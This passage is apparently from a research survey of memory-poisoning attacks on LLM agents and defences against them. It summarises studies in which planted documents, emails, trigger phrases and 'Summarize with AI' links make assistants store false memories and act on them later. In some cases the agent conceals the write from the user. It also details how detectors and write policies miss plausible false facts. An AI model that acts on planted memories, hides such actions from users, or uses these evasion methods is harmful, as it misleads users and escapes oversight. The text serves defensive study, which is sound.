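Attackers can also adapt. *MemIncept*, a later query-only attack, spreads the manipulation over harmless-looking queries that together bias the agent, so no single record has to look malicious.

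### A document that plants a false memory about the user

Giving each user a separate memory doesn't protect a user whose own assistant reads the attacker's text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document, web page or code repository that a user gives to an assistant. The attacker's text makes the assistant store a false memory about the user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant.

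They looked for a single template that would work with many documents and many false memories. One language model proposed wordings, another explained why some had failed, and the process kept those that worked best. A further step could rephrase the false memory to resemble the user's likely requests, so that a search of the memory store would find it more easily.

The researchers tested six models on 700 combinations of document and false memory. In 500, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's beliefs or preferences, and in 200 it concerned the assistant's actions, such as how to handle files. They then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. The table gives the rates for later requests on a related topic, with conversation first and actions second.

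| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 94% / 98% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 92% / 96% | 54% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 90% / 95% | 83% / 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 91% / 95% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 95% / 95% | 85% / 80% |

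The write rates apply when the model calls a memory tool, as ChatGPT does. They were lower when a separate program selected what to save from the conversation, from 13.6% to 86.4% for conversation and from 5.5% to 82.5% for actions.

An attack has to succeed at all three stages, so a high rate at one stage can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a retrieved false memory in 60% of the action tests, but it had stored only 6.5% of such memories. Its three rates multiply to about 4%. The researchers put overall success on related requests at 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model. Success on unrelated requests never exceeded 5%.

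The best-known figure from *Hidden in Memory*, 60% to 89%, is the rate at which models acted on a memory they had already retrieved. The abstract in the ICML listing presents it as a share of successful injections, which would make the attack sound more reliable than the results support.

The harness also affected how many false memories a model stored. GPT-5.5 stored almost every one in a setup modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer when given documents and memory tools in the style of Anthropic or Google. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted memories about actions in more permissive setups, so its training may partly explain its resistance.

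Stricter instructions in the system prompt helped some models more than others. The best set reduced the write rate for conversation memories to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When the researchers adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rate on Kimi rose to 64.6%.

### A single email: MemGhost

An attack through a document depends on the user passing it to the assistant, while an email reaches the agent of anyone whose address the attacker knows. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter in which an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later writes to the colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker.

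Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, added the requirement that the user not notice the attack. Their attacker sends one email and receives no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, shows no sign of this in its reply, and acts on the memory in a later session.

The researchers trained a language model, MemGhost, to write such emails. They tested each draft on a local imitation of a personal agent and scored it on whether the agent saved the false memory and whether the agent's visible reply revealed the attack. Drafts scored much higher if the memory was saved in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session, because notes in other files might never be retrieved. After training, MemGhost could write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

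Zhang and colleagues delivered the emails through a real mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. They tested six models on 56 cases that were not used to train MemGhost. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in background runs and at the user's request in foreground runs. The first four columns of figures are for background runs.

| Model | Written | Concealed | Changed later behaviour | All three | All three, foreground |
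|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

The study does not report retrieval separately. Its rates for later behaviour are probably too high for false memories in general, because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the test cases. They put the false memories from 200 candidate cases directly into the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases that changed its behaviour. The 56 test cases came from those 108, so the figures show how often an email can plant a false memory of a kind already known to change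 the agent's behaviour.

When an attack failed, the agent's reply sometimes alerted the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not store the false memory in 15 of its background cases, and the totals imply that its reply exposed the attempt in at least 14 of them. In foreground runs, MiniMax-M2.5 accidentally revealed many attacks by printing its private reasoning in its replies. The researchers point out that an agent hides an attack better when it works silently and answers briefly.

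They also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full attack success on OpenClaw then fell to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, or one case in 56, but 23.2% of attacks still succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of these cases, so asking does not prevent the write. Asking helps only if the user reads the answer and acts on it, and no user is there to ask during a background run.

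Automated checks did worse than the inquisitive user. DataSentinel, which screens incoming text, missed 91.59% of the attacks. AgentDoG, which examines the whole trace, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. Detecting an attack may therefore require a person who knows what to look for, even when the complete trace is available.

### Content that survives rewriting: MemPoison

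Many memory systems save only an edited version of the text they receive. Mem0, for example, extracts the statements that seem worth keeping, rewrites them and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks often fail on such systems because the attacks' designers assumed that the agent would store the attacker's words unchanged.

Rewriting is a particular problem for an attack that uses a trigger, because the system may drop the trigger as noise, save it in a different entry from the malicious content, or paraphrase it so that it no longer works. In MemPoison, the attacker joins the trigger and the malicious content in a statement that makes sense only as a whole, so the system is more likely to keep them together. An optimisation procedure also makes the trigger resemble a name, because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they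 rewrite text.

The memory must then come up when the trigger appears and stay hidden otherwise. For a trigger $\tau$, the attacker puts it into a batch of $B$ sample texts and computes the embedding $z_i$ of each result. The optimisation reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \mu_\tau \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_\tau$ is the average of the $z_i$. This draws all texts that contain the trigger close together, so a later request with the trigger lands near the planted memory. Another term keeps the group away from ordinary texts. The attacker computes all this with an embedding model on his own machine, and Wang and colleagues report that the triggers also work on agents that use other embedding models.

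They tested several kinds of agent and memory system and report attack success rates of up to 0.95. That is the best result, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate. The attack also takes two steps. The attacker first plants content through a message in a shared workplace chat or an outside document, and a trigger must then appear in a later request. The attacker can put the trigger in a second document, send the request himself, or choose wording that the victim is likely to use. MemGhost and sleeper memory poisoning don't need this second step.

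A different benchmark, also named *MemPoison* (July 2026), tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories moved between 54.67% and 66.87% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned memories from tools or other agents had this effect more often than those from users.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a repeat test of four attacks that don't use a special trigger, including GhostWriter and the one from *Hidden in Memory*, on four open-source memory systems with 100 cases. Changes meant to make the malicious text easier to retrieve lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, but 77.9% when the memory system rewrote it first.

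Studies that insert a false memory by hand and measure its effect can therefore overstate the danger. But an attacker can optimise for the whole process. An attack that Zang and colleagues built this way changed the agent's behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method.

### Attacks that appear only over time

Most of these experiments test a poisoned memory once, in a later session. Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary studied longer sequences in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps taken by an agent with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The colleague describes the study in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*.

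Evaluations that checked one step at a time could miss the backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives, so the agent's actions before then are normal. The colleague compares it to a sentence slipped into an employee's notebook saying that a certain person's requests are already approved. The employee may finish several unrelated tasks correctly before that person makes a request.

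Slow drift is also hard to detect because the agent's behaviour changes only a little at each step, so a check that compares neighbouring steps finds nothing wrong. Only a comparison with a much earlier step reveals the change. A monitor would have to keep a record of that step, and some of the records may have expired by the time anyone looks.

The researchers examined 2,614 trajectories, but that is not the number of successful attacks. Their finding is about where in a sequence the evidence appears, and it would matter even if such attacks were rare.

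### From simulations to deployed products

Pulipaka and colleagues came closest to testing real products. They tried a sample of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. They had chosen these cases from attacks that already worked in their simulation, so the results show that attacks that store a false memory in simulation usually do so in the product too, but they don't give the success rate of a new attack. In the full simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false memories at a far lower rate than 24 in 25. The check also covered only whether the products stored the memory, not how they would behave in later sessions.

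GPT-5.5's results depended heavily on the setup around it, so a rate measured in one setup may not apply to another. It may not apply to the same product a few months later either, because providers can change filters, memory tools and system prompts at any time, as OpenAI did repeatedly after Rehberger's reports. The simulations also leave out much of what a real user would see, such as the notices ChatGPT and Gemini showed Rehberger.

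Most of the experiments also ensure that the agent reads the malicious text and that someone later makes a request on the right topic. In ordinary use, the agent might never open the document, or the user might never return to the subject. Those probabilities depend on how many attackers are trying and what people use their agents for, so a simulation cannot estimate them. MemGhost's 87.5% success rate against GPT-5.4 therefore does not mean that an enterprise should expect most of its agents to hold false memories.

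## MPBench and MemoryDojo: which memories can be poisoned and how well defences work

Researchers have mostly tested memory poisoning with their own agents, attacks and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark makes comparison easier by running the same test cases on several systems and scoring them the same way. MPBench (Dash and colleagues, June 2026) compares different kinds of attack on two agents. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems over long series of tasks. Neither benchmark covers defences designed for memory, so the evidence on those comes from smaller studies.

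### Four ways to write to memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what decides the content:

- Explicit instruction: something in the context tells the agent to store an item, and the agent stores it as told. The instruction should come from the user, but it may come from a web page.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges new content against that rule.
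- Compaction: the harness saves a summary of the session, as in Unit 42's travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock.
- Experience to procedure: the agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction, and saves the steps as a skill that it can reuse.

An explicit instruction is a direct write, because the text specifies the entry. The other channels are inferred writes, because the model decides what to keep. An investigator can probably trace a direct write more easily, because the source document should contain a sentence that matches the entry. After an inferred write, the document may contain only scattered claims that the model combined and reworded.

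### Nine weaknesses and six attacks

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that let an outsider use these channels.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The rule about what to save is vague | Standing policy |
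| Prompt | The compaction prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage | All except experience to procedure |
| System | Text from every source shares one context | All except experience to procedure |
| System | An outsider can set off compaction by supplying enough text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it | Experience to procedure |
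| System | The agent revises its skills and can build on a planted step | Experience to procedure |

Only two of the nine weaknesses are limits of the model. Developers can address the other seven by rewriting a prompt or changing the harness. However, Dash and colleagues found the weaknesses by analysing how agents work and did not remove them one at a time, so their results don't show which fix would help most.

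The last weakness applies only to agents that improve their own skills, such as Hermes. Hermes treats a step that ran without an error as validated. If an attacker gets a step into a skill, later revisions may depend on its output, and deleting the step could then break the skill.

Three of the six classes of attack have what Dash and colleagues call a strong signal, a pattern that a classifier could find in the text. In explicit command insertion, the attacker writes an instruction for the agent to remember something. Conditional command insertion makes the memory write depend on the user's next ordinary reply, as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several places, often in different words, so that the model treats it as important when summarising the session.

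The other three have a weak signal and read like ordinary content. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a false statement that fits the agent's rule about what to save, such as a claim in a network guide that staff must re-enter their passwords on a certain site. False precedent insertion gives the agent a made-up record of a successful task, in the format the agent uses for its own experiences. Skill-procedure insertion adds a malicious step to a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

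### What MPBench measures

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign cases. Each class of attack has 600 cases except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240 and applies only to Hermes. In each attack case, the agent receives an ordinary task that involves text from the attacker. After the session, a language model judge checks the memory store for the attacker's content. The agent then answers a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the planted entry affected the response.

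Suppose the benchmark runs $N$ cases. The judge finds the attacker's content, or a paraphrase of it, in memory in $n_w$ of them, and the planted entry changes the agent's later response in $n_b$ of those. The attack success rate (ASR) and retrieval success rate (RSR) are

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_w}{N}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{n_b}{n_w}$$

ASR measures only how often an attack writes an entry to memory. RSR is the share of those entries that change the agent's behaviour in a later session. Despite its name, RSR counts an entry as a failure if the agent retrieves it but ignores it.

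Dash and colleagues ran both agents on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with default prompts and memory settings.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | Hermes ASR | Hermes RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
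| Policy-conformant fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Weak | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack succeeds end to end. On Hermes, explicit commands reach memory in 42.67% of cases and change later behaviour in 86.33% of those, so about 37% of these attacks succeed end to end, compared with 8% on OpenClaw. Averaged over all classes, the end-to-end rate is about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

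Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents write and retrieve memories. Hermes has a more permissive rule about what to save, and its compaction threshold is 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. It also loads its memory automatically in every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't change one setting at a time, and the two agents differ in other ways. OpenClaw's low rates also depend on where an entry is stored. The MemGhost emails, which targeted a file that loads automatically, succeeded against OpenClaw far more often.

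MPBench is also limited because Dash and colleagues tested only one model and partly emulated how the attacks arrive. For email, Slack and web browsing, they put the attacker's text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning. The warning may have made the attacks less successful, but the setup guaranteed that the agent saw the text. MPBench excludes memory shared between users, so it doesn't cover attacks such as MINJA.

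### MemoryDojo: what happens after the write

MPBench tests each attack with one follow-up question. Yang and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft studied what happens as the agent keeps working and its memory keeps changing. They built 155 trajectories of 3 to 60 task sessions each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run, the attacker's text appears once, in the result of a tool call, usually during the first session, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks.

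In 93 trajectories all the tasks come from one domain, and in 31 they come from all four. The remaining 31 repeat these mixed-domain tasks after the researchers have added an average of 48 harmless conversations to the memory.

Yang and colleagues also use the abbreviation RSR, but theirs is the share of later sessions in which the retrieved text contains some of the attacker's content, whether or not the agent acts on it. It isn't comparable with the RSR in MPBench, so it appears as "retrieved" in the table below. The results are for single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna, and each cell gives the rate for a plain attack followed by the rate for an optimised one.

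| Memory system | What it stores | Written | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% / 97.9% | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% / 100% | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | Core memory, conversation history and an archive | 98.9% / 95.7% | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
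| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% / 77.4% | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 97.9% / 98.9% | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

For the optimised attack, another model rewrote the attacker's text using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. This improved the attack most on Letta, where the text reached the agent's context only slightly more often, but the agent followed it much more often once it was there.

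MemoryDojo, like MPBench, found that a successful write often has no later effect and that the memory's design makes a large difference. Graphiti almost always stored the attacker's text, but its searches return short facts about relations, which often omit the instruction. An investigator who found the text in Graphiti's store could not assume that the model had ever received it.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues ran Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash, the optimised attack appeared in the context of every later session, but the agent carried it out in only 15.09% of tasks.

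The results for Letta complicate MPBench's explanation of why Hermes was so vulnerable. Letta always places its core memory in the context, much as Hermes does, and the optimised attack affected 46.3% of later tasks. In the mixed trajectories, however, adding the harmless conversations reduced retrieval from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the attack affected no later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. Automatic loading therefore seems to help an attacker only if the planted entry gets into the automatically loaded part.

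The harmless history also weakened the attack on the other four systems, which fits Sunil and colleagues' finding that genuine memories compete with planted ones. But an attack that affects few tasks can still affect many runs, because a long run gives it more chances to succeed. With Memora, the attack affected 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs had at least one affected task.

MemoryDojo also shows that poisoned entries spread. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, which creates a new entry with the same content. Of the sessions that retrieved the optimised attack in the single-domain tests, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. In those sessions, deleting the original entry would still have left poisoned content in the context. Memora could also retrieve a poisoned session through a link from a harmless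 fact, so a search for suspicious facts might miss the source.

### Detectors and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection detectors on MPBench attacks. PromptArmor, the most successful, uses a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters to check the text before the agent reads it.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False alarms |
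|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor catches most attacks that contain visible instructions or similar patterns, but fewer than half of those that read as plausible facts. Its false alarm rate is about 1%, so an enterprise whose agents read 10,000 benign documents a day would get about 100 false alarms. If the agents also read ten documents containing plausible false facts that day, PromptArmor would miss about six of them, and somebody would have to find the other four among about 104 alerts.

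Even the 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. The reported percentages fit a test on about 300 benign examples, which would mean PromptArmor raised three false alarms. With so few, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, or 20 to 300 false alarms a day in this example.

Training the detectors on memory poisoning had mixed results. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose to 46.66%, but its false alarm rate also rose, to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks overall than the original.

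Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of GhostWriter emails that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Sunil and colleagues note that moderation tools had already failed against MINJA because its queries looked harmless.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) argues that a better detector would not solve this problem. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes the open-source memory system Aegis, and tested Aegis with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer as fact. One wrong answer was that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when she has 20.

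The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens every entry before storing it, but it rejected none of them. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections.

A sentence that gives the wrong number of playlists doesn't look suspicious, and the screening program would need the right number to reject it. A program can sometimes look up the correct information, for example by comparing a new supplier's address with the company's records. But the memory may be the only record of a user's habits and preferences.

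### Deciding what to store

Instead of looking for attacks, a write policy decides which entries deserve a place in memory. The defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, called AM-Sentry, has three such policies. The loosest has a language model judge whether an entry would be useful later. The middle one has the model score the entry from 0 to 1 on its origin $o$, trustworthiness $r$, type $t$ and future usefulness $u$. It then calculates

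$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

and stores the entry if the usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

Suppose an unknown sender emails an instruction to copy him in on all contracts. Instructions have a type score of 1.0 and untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so $V$ is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and the policy rejects the entry. Now suppose the email gives only a new address for a colleague. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so $V$ is 0.08. If the model also rates the address as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 and the policy stores it. The researchers introduce GhostWriter with this same attack, so it isn't surprising that the middle policy still admitted most of the malicious entries in many of their tests.

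Under the strictest policy, one model checks each entry against a list of seven items, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts existing memories. A second model then looks for signs that the email manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of the malicious entries with three of the four models tested, and 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

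AM-Sentry can screen entries again at retrieval, when it has the user's request. Adding this screen to the strictest policy reduced end-to-end attack success to below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. Without any defence, the average activation rate was about 60%.

The loss of usefulness was small. In a simulated working week, the match between one agent's answers and the reference answers usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who had read the formula would know to present an instruction as contact information.

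The *MemPoison* benchmark compares several defences on the same attacks. Without a defence, poisoned memories corrupted more than half of the responses. A language model that judged each entry before storage reduced this share to 17.84%, a consistency check to 20.09%, and sanitisation to 27.27%. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source was the least effective defence, with 52.42% of responses still corrupted. Accuracy on clean memories stayed between 92.98% and 93.98% with every defence.

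Checks at the write step can also miss poisoned records. Yang and colleagues point out in their discussion of *MemPoison* that some records become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later event triggers them. A check that examines each record separately may therefore accept them all.

### Ranking memories by provenance

The poor result for source ranking is surprising because provenance labels seem well suited to stopping poisoned entries that sound plausible. A program can record that an entry came from a web page without knowing whether the entry is true. Aegis labels entries this way, but Karunanidhi's tests show why the labels are hard to use.

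Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum. Leaving out the smaller terms, the score of a memory $m$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how closely the memory matches the query and $\tau$ is the trust value of its source. Untrusted sources have a trust value of 0 and the user's own conversations 0.7. A genuine memory therefore outranks an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t / w_s$.

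With Aegis's default weights of $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. The default weights therefore barely changed accuracy, which was 31.7% instead of 30%.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But every untrusted memory now lost 0.245 points relative to the user's own conversations, while matching the query added at most 0.45. In a large store, some trusted memory almost always matched the query well enough to rank higher.

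To measure how much trust ranking can reduce accuracy, Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the genuine ones that contained the answers as untrusted. Accuracy was 85.83% without trust ranking and 4.17% with it. None of the memories that contained an answer reached the context, and the agent mostly replied that it didn't know. This could easily happen in practice, since an agent that handles email learns many true and useful things from outsiders.

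Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight large enough to stop an attacker would also shut out genuine outside information. This conclusion rests partly on the formula, because Karunanidhi tested only two settings and one kind of attack. Notably, though, a company's own researcher reported that its default protection had no measurable effect.

Karunanidhi proposes a quota on how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested one. Its effect would depend on its size. In the undefended test, false memories filled 20% of the context, or about three of the 15 retrieved entries. A quota of three would have let all of them in, and a quota of one might still have let in a false entry while keeping out a true one.

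### Limiting what an entry can do

A defence can also restrict how the agent uses its stored entries, on the assumption that some will be false. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a system that permanently records each entry's origin when the agent writes it. An entry from an untrusted source cannot authorise an important action unless independent evidence has raised its status. If a planted note directs the agent to send files to a stranger's address, the agent refuses because the address came from an untrusted source, even if nobody has recognised the note as malicious.

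The origin has to stay fixed because an attacker can otherwise disguise it. For example, the agent might summarise a web page and store the summary as its own work. A trusted tool might repeat the attacker's claim, or the attacker might plant the same claim in several places so that it seems independently supported.

The system blocked all 1,152 attacks in a test with eight models and four published attack methods, while undefended agents followed 38.2% of them. Protected and undefended agents each completed 264 of 384 benign tasks. Against one attack method, which stole data, tracking how an entry was derived gave no protection, and using a language model to judge the content let 43.8% of attacks through.

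This is the best result of any defence discussed here, but it comes from the system's designers. It also depends on the harness recording origins correctly and on somebody deciding which actions are important. It's less clear how much the method would help against a false fact that only changes an answer, as in Karunanidhi's test.

### The cost on harmless traffic

Agents spend nearly all their time on harmless content, and a defence has to process that content too. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this burden by running four simple defences on five long conversations without attacks.

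The two defences that needed the least computation never blocked anything. One looked for eight patterns typical of injections. The other rejected text that didn't come from the user, but the conversations had no information about origin, so it treated everything as the user's. Its perfect record is therefore no evidence of how provenance checks would perform on a mixture of emails, web pages and chats.

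A third defence, which had a language model check each message before storage, blocked 0.4% of the messages. The fourth checked memories at retrieval and dropped 2.2% of those it examined, but because each question retrieved ten memories, 14.9% of the questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, a reviewer and Bhowmik found good reason to distrust only two.

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four used 4.5% more tokens. Bhowmik suggests that the retrieval check made more mistakes because it received each memory as a short fragment, without the user's question or the message it came from. Supplying both might help, but Bhowmik hasn't tested this.

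An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 percentage points to the retrieval check. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions.

### Proposals that still need testing

Several commonly recommended defences have little or no direct evidence behind them. Dash and colleagues propose source isolation, which would stop an agent from treating outside content like the user's own words when it decides what to store. They also suggest compaction prompts that keep trusted and untrusted text apart, and monitoring that checks stored entries against what the agent has permission to do. They tested none of these. The comparison between Hermes and OpenClaw gives some support to their other recommendation, a narrower rule about what to save.

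*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, proposes scoring each memory entry for risk. An entry gains 30 points for wording that tries to influence future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar contact or supplier, 40 for contradicting an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking. The harness would reject or quarantine risky entries, or ask the user about them. Faizan briefly simulates one attack but reports no error rates. A false preference that contradicts no existing memory and mentions no unfamiliar contact or supplier could score close to zero.

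Asking users to confirm memory entries could help, since a user often knows whether a claim about her is true. But none of these studies measured how often users would spot a false entry, or how soon they would start approving everything. An ordinary "yes" in a conversation is also poor evidence of consent, because an attacker using conditional command insertion can get the agent to ask an innocent question first. A useful confirmation would have to show the entry's exact text and source, separately from the chat.

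An enterprise can add any of these checks if it runs its own harness, but with provider-hosted memory it can use only those the provider offers.

Expiring old entries is easier to set up but also has not been tested directly. MemoryDojo gives indirect evidence that planted entries lose influence as an agent keeps working. In the mixed trajectories, the share of tasks affected fell over time for four of the five memory systems, but it stayed at about 15% for Letta after more than 30 sessions. An agent that acts on an old entry may also write a new one with a later date. Every entry derived from the original would have to keep its expiry date, which the harness could ensure only if it recorded where each entry came from.

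## Companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories

Most of the evidence on memory poisoning comes from researchers who attacked test agents or their own accounts. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that 31 ordinary companies had tried it on the public, using web links containing instructions for people's AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

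### A link that writes the user's message

Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a prepared request. Opening one starts a new chat with the request filled in, and the assistant often begins to answer immediately. A company can put such an address behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The reader gets a summary, but the request also asks the assistant to remember the company. In the most aggressive cases, the request included a whole advertisement that listed the product's features.

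Suppose an employee clicks one of these buttons under a blog post about hotels. Her assistant summarises the post and saves a note that she prefers this blog for hotel advice. A month later, she asks for a hotel in Vienna. The assistant gives the blog's suggestions more weight, and she has no reason to connect the answer with the button.

Here the assistant receives the instruction as the user's own message, whereas in an indirect prompt injection it finds the instruction in a page or an email. A defence that separates the user's words from outside content would therefore treat the instruction as the user's, and a log of who requested the memory write would list the user. Dash and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot pose as the user, so MPBench doesn't cover this route. The provider's application can detect that the text came from a link and not from the keyboard, so it could ask the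 user before saving anything in that first exchange. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot, its own assistant, does this.

To demonstrate the method, Microsoft made up a productivity website and clicked its button. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots of the resulting memory entry, which was dated 29 January 2026 and appeared under the user's interests. It recorded that the assistant had summarised an article from the site and treated the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. A user who found this entry months later could easily mistake it for something she had said.

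### From a marketing blog to 31 companies

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for marketers. One is CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Microsoft named another, AI Share URL Creator, in an earlier version of its post.

Metehan Yesilyurt, a marketer who specialises in search engines, had introduced the CiteMET method in June 2025. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025), he wrote that websites were losing visitors from Google and could win some back through AI assistants. He called the method "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank well in search results. He suggested that online shops promote their AI share buttons before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would remember the brand when the sales began. He also offered a free link generator and a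 WordPress plugin.

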